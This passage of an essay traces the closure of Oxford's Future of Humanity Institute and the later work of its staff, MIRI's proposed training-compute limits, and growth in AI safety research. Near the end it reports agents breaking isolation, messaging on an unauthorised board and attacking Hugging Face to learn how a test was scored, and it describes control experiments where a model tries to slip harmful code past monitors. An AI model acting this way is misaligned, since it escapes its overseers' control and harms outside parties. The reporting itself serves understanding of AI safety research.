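The delays did more damage when FHI needed to move fast. One former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI had lost a recruit because the faculty was slow. A larger loss came during the first wave of COVID-19, when FHI researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project. The project provided analysis for officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the forecasting, wanted to add medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have warned of a second wave.

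A philanthropic funder offered to pay for the expansion, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have spent the money on outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. Some FHI staff believe that delays like this led to deaths. Nobody can really check that, because it depends on whether governments would have acted on the forecasts. Rules about paying outside contractors may be sensible in an ordinary year. Kulveit complained only that universities process grants more slowly than a crisis unfolds, and he worried that the same would be true of other risks FHI studied.

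FHI was not short of money when its troubles became serious. An anonymous commenter on the forum post of Sandberg's report guessed that it still had at least £10 million in 2020, based on Sandberg's remark that a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent. If that is roughly right, FHI could have gone several years without raising more money, so a ban on hiring would hurt it much sooner than a ban on fundraising.

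For a long time FHI's own operations staff made up for the delays by working very long hours. Bostrom recalls that Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. Flynn, who was there, says this is no exaggeration. He is grateful to his former colleagues but doesn't want anyone to imitate them, because the work damaged their health, their family lives and sometimes their careers.

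Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that this culture was one of the reasons he left. He wrote that FHI praised people for working absurdly hard when it should have fixed a situation that was plainly dysfunctional and, in his day, still fixable. If he is right, the staff's devotion may have done harm by allowing FHI's leaders to put off fixing the problems.

### The freeze of 2020

In 2019 FHI's staff listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document where they could vote on each other's suggestions. One veteran told Ough that many entries were about administrative trouble and that some mentioned the hiring freeze. Yet Ough also reports that the freeze came as a shock in late 2020. The staff may have feared a freeze without really expecting one, or some restrictions may have begun before the official date. Bostrom remembers 2019 and 2020 as a time of new rules and procedures that threw "sand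 into the gears", and he told Ough he wishes he had "pulled the plug" on FHI then.

Sources disagree about who ordered the freeze on hiring and fundraising. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement and Sandberg's report both attribute it to the Faculty of Philosophy, while Ough writes that the university imposed it. The philosophers might have acted out of dislike for the institute's research, but a central administrator would be more likely to worry about cost or legal risk.

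The pandemic could be an innocent explanation for part of the freeze, since many universities cut back on hiring in 2020 while their income was uncertain. It is a poor explanation for the ban on fundraising, because a university worried about its income would normally welcome donors.

A hiring freeze is especially damaging to an institute that depends on short contracts. If 40 people are on three-year contracts that end at an even rate, and nobody is renewed or replaced, about 27 are left after one year, 13 after two and none after three. FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions to its freeze, but by June 2022 it had only as many staff as in 2017.

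In 2021, FHI's AI governance team left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. This was one of two especially damaging departures that year. Sandberg says the team left to escape restrictions the faculty had imposed.

Then in August, Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. He explained why in a letter to Bostrom, which he also sent to FHI's staff and some of its allies, and later showed to Ough. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that FHI had suffered because Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and prioritised his own research over the institute's relationship with the university.

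Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the philosophy faculty. Bostrom called it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and thought it had set FHI back administratively by about a year. He blamed a habit of extreme openness among effective altruists. As Ough reports it, Bostrom objected to the letter's circulation and did not answer its criticisms.

FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy for the institute. According to FHI's staff, this was badly received. James Martin's donation had made FHI possible in 2005, but he had been offering Oxford something new, while Open Philanthropy was asking the vice-chancellor to overrule one of the university's own faculties.

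FHI spent its last years in Trajan House, an office building on the edge of Oxford, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and other charities. The building had a nap room, but university regulations barred FHI's staff from using it. In 2022 FHI lost the ability to update its website. When Singh left that June, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

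### Two scandals

In the summer of 2022 the mood at Trajan House briefly improved. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, planned to give away large sums to protect the long-term future, and people from the building, including FHI staff, repeatedly flew to the Bahamas to see him and his colleagues. Toby Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. FTX collapsed that autumn, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded his customers.

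Ough doesn't mention any grant from Bankman-Fried to FHI, so the damage was probably mostly to its reputation. Effective altruists had promoted him, and FHI now shared an office with their main organisation.

The second scandal was about Bostrom himself. In 1996, when he was 23, he joined a discussion on the Extropians mailing list about offensive ways of putting things. As an example, he gave a crudely worded claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and said he thought it was true. He denied disliking Black people, and used a racial slur to describe how most readers would understand the sentence. He says he apologised within 24 hours.

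Émile Torres found the email many years later. Bostrom heard that Torres was likely to publish it, so he released it himself on 9 January 2023 with a new apology. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unequal outcomes, and that whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability was outside his expertise. Critics thought he should not have left that question open. Some of FHI's staff also disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it insensitive.

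The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or working for FHI. His staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, but it refused to discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director, who was Bostrom. So for months in 2023, when FHI's survival was already in doubt, nobody could speak for it. In August a representative of the university told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his 2023 apology was sincere, and he went back to work. Before the end of the year, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.

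### Four ways out

FHI's senior staff had been looking for a rescue throughout these years. They considered four plans:

- Bostrom would continue to direct the research while a chief executive ran the institute.
- FHI would join one of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing.
- FHI would move from philosophy to the physics faculty.
- FHI would leave Oxford altogether.

The first plan addressed Cotton-Barratt's criticisms most directly, because it would have taken the administration away from someone who, by most accounts, had little interest in it. But it would not have changed the faculty's rules, and a chief executive would still have needed the faculty's agreement to hire anyone. Ough doesn't explain why the plan never went ahead.

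FHI discussed a transfer with the physicists, and when it fell through, FHI's staff suspected that the philosophers had sabotaged it. This failure matters more than the others for judging the philosophy faculty's motives, because a faculty with too few administrators to look after FHI should have welcomed another faculty taking it. If the philosophers did block the move, they either wanted to harm FHI or had some reason to keep it, perhaps connected with its money. But FHI's staff only suspected sabotage, and the physicists may have lost interest on their own after seeing the paperwork.

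FHI's governance team left Oxford, so leaving was clearly possible. The rest of FHI stayed because its staff valued the connection with the university, although by about 2021 AI risk was a much more respectable subject and Oxford's name mattered less to them. To leave, FHI would also have had to agree with Oxford and Open Philanthropy on what to do with the unspent grant, which was in a university account.

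At least one person from FHI's circle prepared to work outside the university. In August 2023, the month the university cleared Bostrom, Toby Newberry, who had worked at FHI and a neighbouring institute, became the director of a newly registered company called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. By the time FHI closed, Bostrom listed himself on his website as the company's principal researcher.

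### The reasons Oxford gave

Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, learned that it was closing from a university IT worker, who came to his desk in March 2024 and told him he would have to return his computer. Bostrom was in the Alps, working on a book. He told Ough that the news was a relief, because he had expected the faculty to let FHI "bleed out". He then resigned from Oxford, according to the *Guardian* report *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*.

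Oxford's public statements were brief and gave no reason for closing FHI. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, and had decided to close FHI after such consideration. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, includes a slightly warmer statement, in which the university called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. When Ough sent the university a detailed list of questions, it replied with the statement it had given the Oxford Times.

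Bostrom says the university told him privately that it did not have the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. When he asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, the university said no. Oxford has not disputed this account.

That reason would have been more convincing in 2019, when FHI was at its largest. By late 2023 the institute had been shrinking for three years, mostly because of the freeze. But it had also lost the administrators who used to spare the faculty much of the work, so even a small FHI may have been a burden.

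### Scandal, hostility or neglect?

Scandal was probably not the main cause of the closure, although newspaper coverage gave a lot of space to the email and to FTX. Neither affair was public when the freeze began in 2020, or when the governance team and Cotton-Barratt left in 2021. The scandals may still have affected the final decision. The faculty decided against renewing the contracts within months of the investigation, and a university that had just cleared someone would be unlikely to admit that the affair still counted against him. At the very least, the suspension used up much of the time FHI had left to find another home.

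Most of FHI's former staff blame hostile bureaucrats. All those who spoke to Ough believed the freezes were meant to throttle the institute. Flynn wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." In remarks to *The Guardian*, quoted by the Oxford Times, Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform" and called the closure "death by bureaucracy". Others wondered about jealousy or personal grudges. Richard Chappell, commenting on the forum, found the ban on fundraising extremely unusual and asked whether Oxford had hurt its own finances for the sake of academic politics.

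The restrictions came before the decline, so they could have caused it, but slow paperwork is not evidence of malice. Even the fundraising ban has a mundane explanation, because more money would have meant more hiring and more work for an office that was already behind.

It is harder to see why FHI couldn't use its own money to fix a shortage of administrators. It had millions of pounds that it was not obliged to spend on any particular topic, so it could presumably have paid for several people in the faculty's office. Either nobody proposed this, or the faculty refused, or the real problem was a lack of trust, which money would not have fixed. FHI's argument that the faculty was hostile would be much stronger if it could show that the faculty had turned down such an offer.

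Poor management is the explanation that covers the longest period. Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaints go back to the early 2010s, and Cotton-Barratt made similar ones in 2021. By all accounts Bostrom spent little time dealing with the faculty, and he preferred to work at night, when no committees met. Sandberg concedes this neglect and adds that FHI made several serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how they would react. He was loyal to FHI, so his admission carries more weight than an opponent's criticism would. Carla Zoe Cremer, the former FHI scholar who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, told Ough that Bostrom's leadership was autocratic and ignored signs of trouble. She thought his stubbornness was good in a philosopher but risky in the head of an institute with political problems.

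Ó hÉigeartaigh expects that Bostrom's handling of the faculty was the biggest cause of the closure. He knew both sides, but he had left years before the freeze and offered this as a prediction, not as something he had seen. Bad management explains why the faculty was annoyed, but not why it chose a freeze. It could have demanded a new manager, or announced a closing date and given everyone time to find other jobs. Instead, the freeze lasted more than three years, and much of the harm fell on junior researchers who had no part in the quarrel.

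Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, pointed to the old disagreement about whether journal papers or useful ideas mattered more, which he described to Ough as a difference in "currency". That disagreement dated from FHI's first years, so it can't explain a freeze in 2020 unless something else had also changed. The most likely change was the unrestricted grants of 2017 and 2018, which made FHI less dependent on the kind of work that philosophers respected and paid for the growth that made it so hard to administer.

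Readers of Sandberg's report had a similar argument about prestige. One asked why FHI had needed to manage its relationship with Oxford when it brought the university money and fame. Others answered that Oxford gives its institutes more prestige than it gets from them, and that a group can be very influential without being prestigious. Another thought that an ordinary philosophy faculty, shown a list of FHI's best-known ideas, would see rather few papers for nearly two decades. Cotton-Barratt suggested that FHI had at first benefited from Oxford's prestige but would later have given Oxford more than it had received. But the philosophers would have had to value what FHI was famous for, and an academic from another department told Ough that they didn't seem to have much regard for it.

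### The Global Priorities Institute

The same faculty had a similar institute, which offers a test of some of these explanations. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, including the ethics of the long-term future and the risks of AI. It had close ties to effective altruism, and Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, worked there. Its offices were also in Trajan House.

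The Global Priorities Institute's *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* (2021) advertised a four-year research post in the Faculty of Philosophy when FHI was mostly unable to hire. So by 2021, at least, the freeze on FHI was not part of a general halt to hiring in the faculty, and the philosophers can't have objected to every institute concerned with the far future.

| | FHI | GPI |
|---|---|---|
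| Opened | 2005 | 2018 |
| Main disciplines | Philosophy, computer science, mathematics, biology, policy | Philosophy, economics, psychology |
| Typical publications | Books, technical reports and papers in many fields | Journal articles and working papers in its three disciplines |
| Director | Nick Bostrom throughout | Hilary Greaves, later Eva Vivalt |
| Hiring in 2021 | Frozen, with occasional exceptions | Advertised at least one post |
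| Closed | April 2024 | July 2025 |

Unlike FHI's, GPI's work looked like ordinary academic research. Its members published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and the *American Economic Review*, and its economics trainees went on to doctoral programmes at universities such as Stanford and MIT. A philosopher on the faculty could read a GPI paper and judge its quality. GPI also survived the departure of its founding director, whereas FHI never tried changing directors. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt explained that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to run GPI, and credited Greaves with building a community of philosophers and economists.

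GPI's conventional style of research evidently got it through the years when FHI was frozen, and when FHI closed, GPI seemed to show that a similar institute could get along with the faculty by behaving more conventionally. Ough made this argument in his 2025 book, and an academic with links to the faculty drew the same contrast for him. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI and after only seven years. Its website gives no reason. GPI may have lost its funding, its senior researchers may have wanted to do other things, or the faculty may have become as difficult for GPI as it had been for FHI.

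Other evidence suggests that Oxford had not turned against FHI's subject matter. Within four months of closing FHI, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, which promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. The lab had entirely new staff and showed much more interest in classical philosophy than FHI had. FHI's old neighbour, the Uehiro Centre, has survived. It works on practical ethics, which philosophers recognise as part of their field. The University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute* describes its conversion from a centre into an institute under Roger Crisp, Oxford's Professor of Moral Philosophy.

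Most likely, FHI neglected a relationship it depended on, and then grew so fast that the faculty lost patience. The philosophers had little reason to make an effort for work they did not much admire, and by the time of the scandals, FHI had few friends left in Oxford to defend it. At the pub gathering that former staff call FHI's wake, Ord said that its death had been "overdetermined". Some people in the faculty quite possibly wanted FHI gone too, but no public evidence proves it.

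### What the faculty's records could settle

The minutes of whichever body approved the freeze in 2020 would be the most useful document. They should show who made the decision and what reason they gave before anyone had to defend it to journalists. They might also show whether the faculty offered to lift the freeze on certain conditions. If it did, and FHI ignored them, the charge that the faculty was hostile would look much weaker. If it set no conditions, FHI's staff would have a good case that the freeze was a slow way of closing the institute.

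The faculty's accounts could show how much staff time FHI took up and how much of that time its grants paid for. Donors often contribute less than public funders towards a university's running costs, so each new researcher at FHI may have left the faculty slightly worse off. The accounts would also show what happened to the rest of the £13.3 million.

Letters between the philosophers and the physicists would show who ended the talks about a transfer, and the documents behind the late 2023 decision would show whether anyone mentioned the email.

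Some of this could become public without the faculty's help. Oxford is subject to Britain's freedom of information law, although it could withhold personal details and some internal advice. FHI's former leaders must also have received notice of the freeze, probably in writing, but they have not published it either.

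## Who carries on the institutes' work now?

Half a year after the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed, its best-known researchers were still working on its questions, but in different places and usually on one question each. MIRI has kept its name and leaders but now does different work. The study of AI risk, which both institutes helped to start, has meanwhile grown far beyond them.

### Where FHI's people went

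FHI's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, so FHI's closure three years later did not shut it down. Sandberg describes a similar process as FHI's usual method. The institute would find a neglected topic, develop it in "the sheltered FHI greenhouse", show that progress was possible and then let it continue independently. The governance team might have stayed longer, though, if Oxford had let FHI hire.

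Other people took FHI's interests into AI companies. Ough credits Jan Leike, who spent a period at FHI, with helping create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and engineers train the model to give the kind they preferred. Leike later led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. The same method made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, so his career shows how hard it is to separate safety research from product development. Owain Evans and two of FHI's research scholars helped create a test of whether models tell the truth, and major developers still used it in 2024.

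Some former staff went into government. Jade Leung, who had worked in the governance team, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests advanced models.

Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, which had funded FHI's first years, and works there on AI governance. Anders Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm while finishing *Grand Futures*, a book on the physical limits of what a civilisation could achieve. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build fundamentally safe AI, and Eric Drexler still works on AI strategy.

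Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about how people might live if superintelligence turned out well. He told Ough that he had not become more hopeful. He had written about the dangers when that seemed urgent, and now thought it was time to describe the good outcome too. *Deep Utopia* may be his last book, because books take years and he expects human-level AI soon. In a 2025 paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he proposed that companies whose shares are open to investors around the world should develop human-level AI.

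Former colleagues can still write papers together, but it takes more effort. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom shared offices when they wrote their 2012 paper on "oracle" AI. By late 2024 Armstrong was at a start-up, Sandberg had joined a Swedish research centre and Bostrom had his own small company.

### MIRI since 2025

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and by June 2026 it was on sale in seven other languages.

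MIRI judged the book's reception mostly from its own experience. It reported that millions of people had viewed interviews or appearances by the two authors, that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. MIRI admitted that it was too early to assess the effect with confidence. The book lost money after production and promotion costs, but MIRI had not expected to profit.

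One commenter on MIRI's appeal for donations asked which past projects had been major successes and how MIRI could tell, which had failed, and what this record showed about the team's ability to carry out its next projects. These are fair questions, since the campaign's best evidence so far is about the attention it has drawn. MIRI did plan to hire someone in 2026 to measure which kinds of communication and argument were working.

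Another forum commenter, replying to *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, raised the more basic objection that very intelligent people give confident but completely different estimates of how hard alignment is, which suggests that "we probably don't know what we're talking about yet." The two camps' messages to the public may also cancel each other out. As a compromise, the commenter proposed slowing down while working hard on alignment.

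MIRI's governance researchers have a partial answer, because their case for a halt does not depend on the certainty expressed in the book's title. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify one, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. A critic would have to argue for a much lower probability or show that a halt would be worse.

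#### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that eventually includes almost every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model:

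- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and the coalition monitors the training.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the legal maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

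To enforce this, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and move any large group of them into monitored buildings. Outside those buildings, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rough calculation shows what a cheat could do with a cluster of that size. At about half its top speed, an H100 does around 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them do 1.6 × 10¹⁶. The time needed to reach each limit is

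10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about two years.

A small hidden group could therefore cross the lower limit quickly, but would need two years to reach the upper one.

However, researchers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same number of operations, so a fixed limit would gradually become too generous. The draft therefore also bans some research on AI algorithms, and inspectors would look for violations through interviews and whistleblowers. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because research is harder to detect than a chip factory. MIRI is proposing it after two decades of choosing its own research without asking permission.

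Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up useful technology, surrender the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. Senator Bernie Sanders similarly told viewers of a forum he held in April 2026 on the existential threat from AI that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the subject (quoted in MIRI's *Announcing*, 2026).

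The draft is more moderate than MIRI's slogan because it doesn't restrict small models. On its website, MIRI says the only reasonable response is "to stop AI development altogether" until somebody solves alignment.

#### Staff and money

Late in 2025 MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky. Its median budget for 2026 was about $8 million: $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research (mostly on governance) and $2.6 million for running the organisation. That is slightly more than MIRI spent in 2020, when its team was largest and its spending as a research institute peaked.

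MIRI is also unusually secure financially for the moment. It says its winter fundraiser and the two large gifts that followed roughly tripled its reserves. If it began with the $10 million it had expected, it now has about $26 million, enough for three years at its planned rate of spending.

Much of MIRI's outreach now looks like journalism. In 2026 it started AI StopWatch, which publishes daily news and commentary on subjects such as jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will also listen to its writers on human extinction. That summer, a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted six papers from MIRI's governance team. MIRI's mathematicians rarely appeared at such prestigious conferences, so its policy research may have brought it closer to the machine learning profession than its technical research did.

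By the autumn, MIRI was saying on its news page that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It cited a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees, and several incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their makers' control.

### Research on systems that exist

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on governance and other work. His estimate for 2022 was about 400. In 2016 MIRI had seven technical researchers.

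McAleese counted the staff of organisations he could identify, so he may have missed academics who do relevant work in ordinary departments. The total also depends on who counts as a safety researcher at a company, since someone who makes a chatbot more obedient could reasonably be counted or left out. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement lists AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised academic centres as places where these researchers work. FHI had an incentive to overstate its influence, but the careers of its alumni support its account.

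The larger change is that researchers now have machines to study. For example, MIRI's *Corrigibility* left the shutdown problem unsolved in 2015. The Global Priorities Institute lists several publications by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and his colleagues on a possible solution.

Thornley proposes building an agent that compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Suppose a machine scores 10 points if it runs all day and 4 if someone switches it off at noon. An ordinary agent would give up 1 point to disable the switch. Thornley's agent has no preference between a whole day with 10 points and a half day with 4. Giving up a point would leave it with 9 for a whole day or 3 for a half day, which is worse in both cases, so it leaves the switch alone. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), he and four colleagues trained simple agents to find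 their way around a grid, and the agents learned to behave roughly like this. These agents are far simpler than a system that can write software, but the experiment was a test the idea could have failed, and most work on the problem in 2015 included no such test.

Independent groups now also investigate what commercial systems have done. METR, which tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, began as part of a research centre that Paul Christiano founded. Redwood Research studies "control", which means getting useful work from a model while assuming it may be trying to cheat. In a typical experiment, one team tries to make a model slip harmful code past the safeguards, and another team tries to catch the code with a weaker but more trustworthy model and a few human checks. The second team does not need to know whether the model has good aims, so it can make progress without solving the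 problem MIRI gave up on.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI, METR and Redwood all published reports on 26 August, according to *Fortune*. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

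This looks like a small case of the instrumental convergence that Bostrom wrote about in 2012. A sceptic could reply that the agents had been given a hacking exercise, so we should expect them to hack something. Both sides can at least argue from the agents' own messages, rather than only from thought experiments as in 2005.

METR and Redwood are independent nonprofits, as MIRI is, but they depend on companies in a way that the early institutes did not. Yudkowsky could think about superintelligence without anyone's permission, whereas METR needs a company to provide its models and, after an accident, its records. A company can refuse or show only part of what it has, and an evaluator that expects to need access next year has a reason not to offend it. So far this is a worry about incentives more than a documented failure.

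Experimental research also costs more than theoretical work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports a single year's funding commitments to FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. They total about twice what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in its four general grants from 2016 to 2020. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is still among the main supporters, alongside Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

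### Questions that still have no method

FHI was interested early in whether a computer program could have experiences that matter morally. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom argued that running two identical copies of a conscious brain would produce two experiences, not one. If he was right, a company running a program that suffers would double the suffering by running a second, identical copy. His claim seems difficult to disprove by experiment.

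The most developed approach to assessing whether AI systems are conscious is in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by Patrick Butlin and many colleagues that FHI lists among its key papers. They identified the features that each leading scientific theory of consciousness treats as important, then checked AI systems for those features. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

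The method assumes that consciousness depends on what a system computes, so silicon could support it as well as cells do. If consciousness needs something biological, a machine could pass every check and feel nothing. Asking the machine won't settle the matter either, because language models have learned from people's descriptions of their own feelings. Researchers have partly turned to surveys of what experts and the public believe, which are useful for predicting how society will react but can't show whether those beliefs are correct.

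Butlin later worked at the Global Priorities Institute, which also closed, so Oxford lost two institutes where people had studied digital minds. Some of this research has moved to AI companies. Kyle Fish, who co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) with Butlin and others, went to Anthropic to study the welfare of its models. He can examine systems that outsiders can't, but it would be costly for a company to find that its product could suffer. It would be better if people without a financial stake in the answer were studying the question too.

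MIRI's agent foundations team has also had to look for support elsewhere. In a comment on a June newsletter from MIRI (2024), a supporter recalled first thinking that MIRI's decision to drop the team was a serious mistake, and drafting an open letter against it. After talking to the team, the supporter concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying in "an org which was not hopeful about their work". The supporter was helping them find a charity that could receive donations on their behalf.

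The commenter hoped that future AI systems might speed up this research, and wanted the theory to be ready for them. That hope looked more realistic by 2026, when an OpenAI model solved a famous problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But that problem was stated precisely, so everyone knew what would count as a solution. The hard part of agent foundations has usually been deciding which theorem would make an AI safer, and an excellent theorem-prover may not help much with that.

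Less money is available for this kind of theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI might cause vast suffering, was seeking $400,000 for 2026. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* gives a budget of $4.1 million to $5.1 million for 13 to 16 people, who study superintelligence, the rights of digital beings and the governance of space. Of the bodies that still exist, Forethought is probably the closest to FHI in its range of subjects.

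### Does anyone need another FHI?

When FHI closed, commenters under *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* looked for a replacement at Oxford. One considered the university's Institute for Ethics in AI but could not think of any idea from it that had changed their thinking. Another named the Global Priorities Institute, which has since closed too, as the closest match because many of its papers could have come from FHI.

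The case for a new FHI is that specialised bodies are bad at finding the next neglected subject. A governance centre has reason to hire people who study governance, and a company has reason to study its own models. FHI worked on AI before there was money in it, and on digital minds when almost nobody else did. If there is another such subject now, it may be no existing organisation's job to notice it.

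Sandberg gives the other side some support, although he thinks FHI could have achieved far more. He warns that organisations can outlive their purpose and use up money that would do more good elsewhere, and he is glad that FHI did not. At FHI's wake, Ord wondered whether nothing would replace it, and whether that might be fine. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years, as Bostrom does, might also prefer to fund work on existing systems rather than an institute whose work takes ten years to produce results.

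Sandberg advises imitators to start by asking which important topics the organisation should pursue, and to keep those topics at the centre of both research and administration. He recommends tolerating eccentrics, hiring curious people for operations as well as research, and not insisting on conventional academic credentials. He also says founders should protect researchers from university bureaucracy without ignoring university politics, and add more structure as the staff grows.

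One of FHI's members told Sandberg that none of this amounts to a template, because FHI depended on a few rare people and the way they worked together. An administrator who copied the organisation chart would be like the islanders in "cargo cult" stories who built imitation airstrips and waited for planes to land. This may be true, but members of any successful group would like to believe it. The way FHI ended also casts some doubt on it, because the rare people were still there and poor administration did much of the damage.

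FHI's short contracts made sense mainly at Oxford. A free-standing institute could offer longer ones and still dismiss people who did not fit. It would lose Oxford's name, but the study of AI risk depends on it much less than it did in 2005.

Forethought's annual budget works out at about $318,000 a person. At that rate, an institute of 40 people, FHI's size at its peak, would cost nearly $13 million a year. A donor could start smaller and use the same money to promise four researchers ten years of funding to work on whatever they thought mattered most. FHI began with about four people and a promise of three years' funding.
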